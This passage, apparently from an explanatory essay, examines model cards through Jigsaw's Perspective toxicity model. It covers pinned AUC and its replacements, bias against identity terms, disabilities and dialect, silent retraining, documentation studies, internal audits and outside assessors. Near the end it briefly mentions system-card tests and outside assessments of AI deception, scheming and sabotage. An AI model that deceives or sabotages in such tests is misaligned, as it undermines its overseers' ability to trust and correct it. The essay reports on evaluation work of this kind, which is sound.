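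The training data is proprietary. The card mentions comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times, labeled by crowd workers, but omits the distribution of groups, which the template requests even for confidential data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows why that information would have been useful. It studied a similar model trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

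To measure this problem, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. One harmless template was "I am a X person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "X people are gross and universally terrible". Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in scores must come from the term. Mitchell and colleagues used an intersectional version of this test set for the card. They acknowledged in the caveats that it covers only a small set of very specific comments.

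### Pinned AUC

The card reports results as pinned AUC, a measure that Dixon and colleagues introduced. Ordinary AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't require a threshold, which suits a service whose customers choose their own.

Dixon and colleagues showed why calculating AUC separately for each group is not enough. They described a hypothetical model that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, it usually ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. But a website applies one threshold to all comments, and many harmless "short" comments score higher than toxic "tall" ones.

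Pinned AUC therefore mixes each group with the rest. Let D be the full test set, Dₜ the comments containing term t, and s a random sample. The mixed dataset and its score are

pDₜ = s(Dₜ) + s(D), where |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

pAUCₜ = AUC(pDₜ).

Half of the mixed dataset contains the term and half comes from the whole test set. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.84 for both "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", which shows that "short" is the group with the problem.

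On the card, version 1 of TOXICITY performs poorly for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performs much more evenly. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives exact figures for versions 1 and 6 on the original template test set. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian".

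Jigsaw's remedy was to add harmless text containing the affected terms to the training data. When Dixon and colleagues tried this with 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, the differences in pinned AUC between terms shrank by about a third. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed in either case.

### Why Jigsaw replaced the measure

Within months of the model cards paper's presentation, Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw, including model cards co-author Lucy Vasserman, showed that pinned AUC can mislead. They removed half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test set and ran version 1 again. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed.

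The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons:

- toxic and harmless comments from the whole test set;
- toxic and harmless comments containing the term;
- toxic comments containing the term and harmless comments from the whole set;
- toxic comments from the whole set and harmless comments containing the term.

Each comparison's weight is its share of all the toxic–harmless pairs. Version 1 failed mainly on the last comparison, because it scored harmless "gay" sentences too high. This comparison makes up 25% of the pairs in the original test set, but only about 17% when half of the harmless "gay" sentences are removed, so the same failure lowers the average less.

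The card avoids this flaw because half of the test sentences for every term are toxic, which keeps the weights equal. In real comments, the toxic share varies with the group mentioned. Of the 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released in 2019, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed five replacements, three of which are AUCs. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data, so a low value is a sign of false alarms. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments from the rest of the data, so a low value is a sign of missed toxicity. Each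 AUC makes only one comparison, so the balance of toxic and harmless comments does not distort it.

The other two, the average equality gaps, compare comments of the same kind. The negative gap, for harmless comments, is

½ − P(a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about the group).

It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means that harmless comments about the group tend to score higher than other harmless comments. The positive gap does the same for toxic comments. On the template sentences, the two versions of TOXICITY had these results:

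| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. Version 6 was much better at this comparison. But its negative gap of 0.47 for "gay" means that a harmless sentence with that word still scored higher than another harmless sentence about 97% of the time, a difference that the pinned AUC of 0.96 barely reflected.

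Borkan and colleagues also found more bias in real comments than in the template sentences. Version 6 clearly improved on version 1 for the short comments that the remedy had targeted, but much less across comments of all lengths. The card correctly showed that the later model was better, but its test made the improvement look more complete than it was.

### Disability and dialect

The card covers terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race. It leaves out disability, although the original test set included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Ben Hutchinson, another co-author of the model cards paper, examined this gap in 2019 with Prabhakaran and other colleagues. Their paper, *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, reports these Perspective scores for short sentences in which people describe themselves, such as "I am a deaf person".

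| How the speaker is described | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Having a mental illness | 0.62 |
| Deaf | 0.44 |
| Blind | 0.39 |
| Simply as a person | 0.08 |
| Tall | 0.03 |

A website using a threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence about mental illness. These short examples probably show the problem at its worst. When Hutchinson and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" in naturally occurring sentences with respectful phrases for disabled people, the score rose by only 0.01 on average, though by more for some disabilities.

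Dialect is a harder omission to fix, because testing with identity terms only covers what a comment is about, not how its author writes. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues trained models on widely used collections of labeled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Sap told Vanian that Perspective had also rated such tweets as toxic. The template test could not have revealed this problem, because an author can write in the dialect without using any identity term.

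Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told Vanian that the company was working with the researchers to improve the tool. In a follow-up email, he cited model cards as part of Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias. But a card can only prompt developers to fix the problems they test for, and the published card did not cover dialect. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compared six tools, including Perspective, and found bias against African American English expressions in most of them.

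### Silent retraining and closure

Mitchell and colleagues used the two versions of TOXICITY to argue that developers should update a card with every new release. Jigsaw continued to publish model cards, but it also retrained the model without always telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text fragments that researchers use to test language models. Perspective rated 21,744 of the fragments as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023.

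The changes also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had stored its Perspective scores. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity, though its text had not changed. Jigsaw had a group for announcing updates but said it could not notify users of every update.

Hartmann and colleagues found that users could not select a fixed version or consult a log of changes. This limits a model card's usefulness, because readers cannot tell whether its results apply to the model they are using. Jigsaw also had not documented who labeled the training data, so outsiders could measure the bias against some dialects but not trace its cause. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. Its failures are well known partly because it published so much, and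 less open competitors may be no better.

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers users no direct help in moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying the scores, and have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and labeling guidelines. Unless Jigsaw releases them, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the tests on the card.

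## How the card was meant to make developers accountable

Jigsaw broke no rule when it retrained TOXICITY without telling users, because model cards are voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues still hoped that cards would make developers more accountable. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) define accountability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* as being answerable for a system, its behavior and its potential impacts. A card only provides information, so whether it makes developers answerable depends on what readers do with it.

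### The argument and its readers

Mitchell and colleagues don't set out their reasoning in order, but it amounts to five steps:

1. Developers publish a card with each model, so people can learn its weaknesses before adopting it.
2. Cards follow a common format, so readers can compare models on fairness as well as accuracy.
3. Users choose models on the basis of these comparisons, which rewards developers who disclose.
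4. Results by group reveal errors that fall more heavily on some people than on others.
5. People affected by a model use its card to understand it and to seek remedies.

The January 2019 revision added a paragraph arguing that developers have a reason to fill in cards, because cards help potential users find the best model for their purposes. The October 2018 version had not mentioned any reward for developers. The revision also replaced "responsible ethical practices" with "responsible transparent and accountable practices" in its description of model reporting. Transparency is easier to verify than ethics, since anyone can see whether a developer has published its results. Accountability is a bigger promise because it requires someone with the power to demand answers, and the paper doesn't specify who that would be.

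Both versions list seven kinds of reader.

| Reader in 2019 | What the reader gains | Change from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning practitioners | Judge how well the model suits its intended uses and track it over time | Were "general users" |
| Model developers | Compare results with other models and plan their own | None |
| Software developers | Design products that use the model's predictions | None |
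| Policymakers | Understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people | None |
| Organizations | Decide whether to adopt the technology | Were "organizations and consumers" |
| People who know machine learning | Learn about ways to adjust the model or combine it with others | Could "weigh in on" these options |
| Affected people | Understand the model better and pursue remedies | Were people affected by a model "deployed without their consent" |

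The revised list focuses more on professionals, since it drops general users and consumers. Removing the words about consent broadens the last entry to include people who agreed to a model's use. But the old wording explained why this group needed help. A job applicant rejected by a screening model, for example, did not choose the model and could not compare it with others.

### What developers disclosed

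Three studies examined how far developers were following the template in 2022. All three drew on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The site labels whatever description a developer uploads as a "Model Card" and does not check its content.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies with 30 GitHub projects that did not mention model cards. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen Hugging Face cards into the categories of the 2019 template. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to search all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face.

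| | Bhat and colleagues | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 132, from several sources | 378, Hugging Face | 32,111, Hugging Face |
| Method | 22 yes/no questions | Sorting of sections by hand | Keyword search |
| Warnings | Out-of-scope uses: 32% | Caveats and recommendations: 0.3% | Limitations: 17.4% |
| Ethics | Any discussion: 35% | Ethics section: 0.3% | Not measured |
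| Performance | Evaluation statistics: under 50% | Metrics section: 6.9% | Evaluation section: 15.4% |

The two figures for ethics differ mostly because the studies sampled different cards. Only one of the Hugging Face cards in Bhat and colleagues' study discussed ethics or bias. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen to write model cards discussed them much more often. The 0.3% in the other study is also a single card, and that study's method may have missed discussions of bias under other headings.

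Headings alone can also be misleading, since 31% of the cards in Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample had an Intended Use heading with nothing under it. Bhat and colleagues counted information as present even if it was incorrect or incomplete, which raises their figures. But they didn't count details that appeared only in a linked research paper, which lowers them. Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to a paper without summarizing its main points.

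One of the most useful cards was Nvidia's for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces. Nvidia warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden and in dark lighting. A buyer could check a camera system against that list. By contrast, Salesforce wrote in one card that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". Leaving out that data does not prevent a model from making more errors for some groups than others, because other information can act as a substitute for race or sex. Only a test by group would reveal those uneven errors.

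Such tests were rare. Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to report results for a whole test set. In Bhat and colleagues' study, fewer than 10% of the documents supported their ethical discussion with concrete measurements. Group results, which most distinguished the 2019 proposal from ordinary documentation, were therefore among the parts developers were least likely to supply.

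In October 2022, only 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. However, among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 47% of the cards had an evaluation section and 39% covered limitations.

### Whether readers can compare cards

More recent cards contain more information, but their format still varies widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) studied the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Roughly 60% of the Hugging Face cards mentioned out-of-scope uses, and a similar share mentioned bias or fairness, although often only superficially. These shares are far higher than in 2022, but the sample was small and chosen for variety, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

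Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licenses under eight. This makes it hard to write software that extracts the same facts from every card. A patient person choosing between a few models could still work out that two headings mean the same thing.

Even with identical headings, readers can compare the numbers on two cards only if both models were tested on the same data, with the same definitions of groups. A smile detector with a false discovery rate of 8% on celebrity portraits may be worse than one with a rate of 12% on blurry office snapshots. Mitchell and colleagues suggested reporting results on several datasets, but few suitable ones existed in 2019. The template's flexibility also makes comparison harder.

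Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 standard fields in a machine-readable format. They also built an automatic scoring system that searches for public documentation and has three language models vote on whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Publishing the scores could embarrass developers into filling the gaps, but the system measures completeness, so a detailed false statement would receive the top score.

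### Whether disclosure pays

The incentive argument is partly circular. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that users could compare models well "if model card reporting becomes standard". Until then, a developer that publishes a high error rate for older men may look worse than a competitor that never tested for it. Disclosure benefits the developer only if buyers treat missing results as a warning sign, and buyers are unlikely to do so while most developers don't publish them.

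Liang and colleagues tested part of this argument with an experiment on Hugging Face. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also a co-author, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models received no new cards. The estimated effect was

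(change in downloads for models with new cards) − (change for control models).

Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch and by 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect was close to zero. For the 16 models in the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday. With so few models, chance could easily explain much of the difference between the batches.

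Even the 29% rise would support only a weak form of the incentive argument. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which leaves little time for new tests of how a model performs for different groups. The experiment therefore measured whether a better description attracts users, but not the harder and more important case of whether users reward a developer for admitting that its model works badly for some people.

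### How people use cards

There is much less research on readers than on cards. Mitchell and colleagues called for studies of how different groups interpret and use the information in cards. One such study, by Crisan and colleagues in 2022, tested interactive cards, which let readers explore a model's behavior. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *MetaGAI*, a benchmark for cards written by language models, the interactive format helped users understand the model. To hold a developer accountable, however, a reader must not only understand the model but also have a choice of models or some power over the developer.

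Someone treated unfairly because of a model must first find out that an organization used it, then identify the version and find its card. The card may then help to show that the developer knew about a weakness or that the organization ignored a warning about out-of-scope use. But the paper does not say what remedy the person could seek, or from whom. People can complain to the developer through the contact address in the template, though the developer has no duty to reply.

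Writing a card may also influence developers even if nobody outside the team reads it. Mitchell and colleagues argued that reporting results by group encourages "forward-looking" analysis. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that displays the card's sections beside the code while data scientists develop a model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered ethical questions more deliberately. This modest evidence suggests that a card is more useful for prompting developers while they work than as paperwork completed afterwards.

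### Who checks the card

In both versions of the 2019 paper, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, intentional or not. They recommended using other methods alongside cards: third-party audits, better ways for users to give feedback, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. They did not assign anyone to check cards or propose a penalty for false ones.

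They also wrote that a card should accompany a model only after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. They did not say who should carry out this review. A year later, five of the nine authors helped to write *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which gives the job to an audit team inside the company. Before launch, the team works through five stages:

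- **Scoping:** The auditors review the product's purpose, the company's ethical principles and the possible social effects.
- **Mapping:** They identify the people involved, interview staff and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
- **Artifact collection:** They gather the model card, the datasheet and other records. If a document is missing, they may require the product team to write it or write it themselves.
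- **Testing:** They try to make the system fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection:** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on remedies and write a final report. The company may decide to abandon the product.

Auditors can thus use the model card as evidence without having to take it on trust. Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary company that wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, and they reuse the 2019 smile-detector card. The auditors learn from the card about the danger of treating a smile as a sign of emotion. In the mapping stage, they also find that the booth would work badly for some autistic people and for people whose cultures have different norms about smiling in photographs. The card lists neither group among its factors. The suggested remedies include retraining the model on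 more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

The example also almost certainly reverses two figures. It describes 85.8% of the faces in CelebA, the detector's training data, as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned, but the dataset consists mostly of light-skinned celebrities. An auditor who relied on these figures would look for problems in the wrong group, so a written record is useful for accountability only if someone compares it with the data.

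Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see, and they can act before a product harms anyone. But they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes independence difficult and that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. In their proposal, auditors also report mainly to colleagues, so the affected people on the 2019 list might never see the findings. The paper's two cases, the photo booth and a tool for detecting child abuse, are both hypothetical, so they don't show that a real company would cancel a profitable product.

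### System cards, legal duties and outside assessors

The companies that build the most capable models now publish documents, often called system cards, that are much longer than the one or two pages proposed in 2019 and cover a product's safeguards as well as the model. According to Mamirov and colleagues, GPT-5's documentation includes tests for deception and for biological and cybersecurity risks, and Claude 4.5's also covers interpretability and the model's possible welfare. The emphasis has also moved from errors that affect some groups more than others to severe harms. Fairness and bias tests earn only 3 points out of 100 in Mamirov and colleagues' scoring system. System cards include some of the outside testing that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. OpenAI has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its assessment of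 deception and sabotage for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card of July 2026.

The law now requires some documentation. Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, which Mamirov and colleagues used as a baseline, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to include accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, much as the 2019 paper proposed. However, the developer must keep this file for the authorities and need not publish it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one, including its intended uses. It also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines for large developers. The 2019 proposal had no such penalty, but these fines don't cover false claims about how well a model works for different groups.

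Outside assessors have also gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. These arrangements are closer to the third-party audits that Mitchell and colleagues recommended than anything a card can provide. But the company being assessed still controls much of what the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions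 and freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

The assessors can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones, which the public cannot do. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version called it "plausible" that the speedup was more than that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
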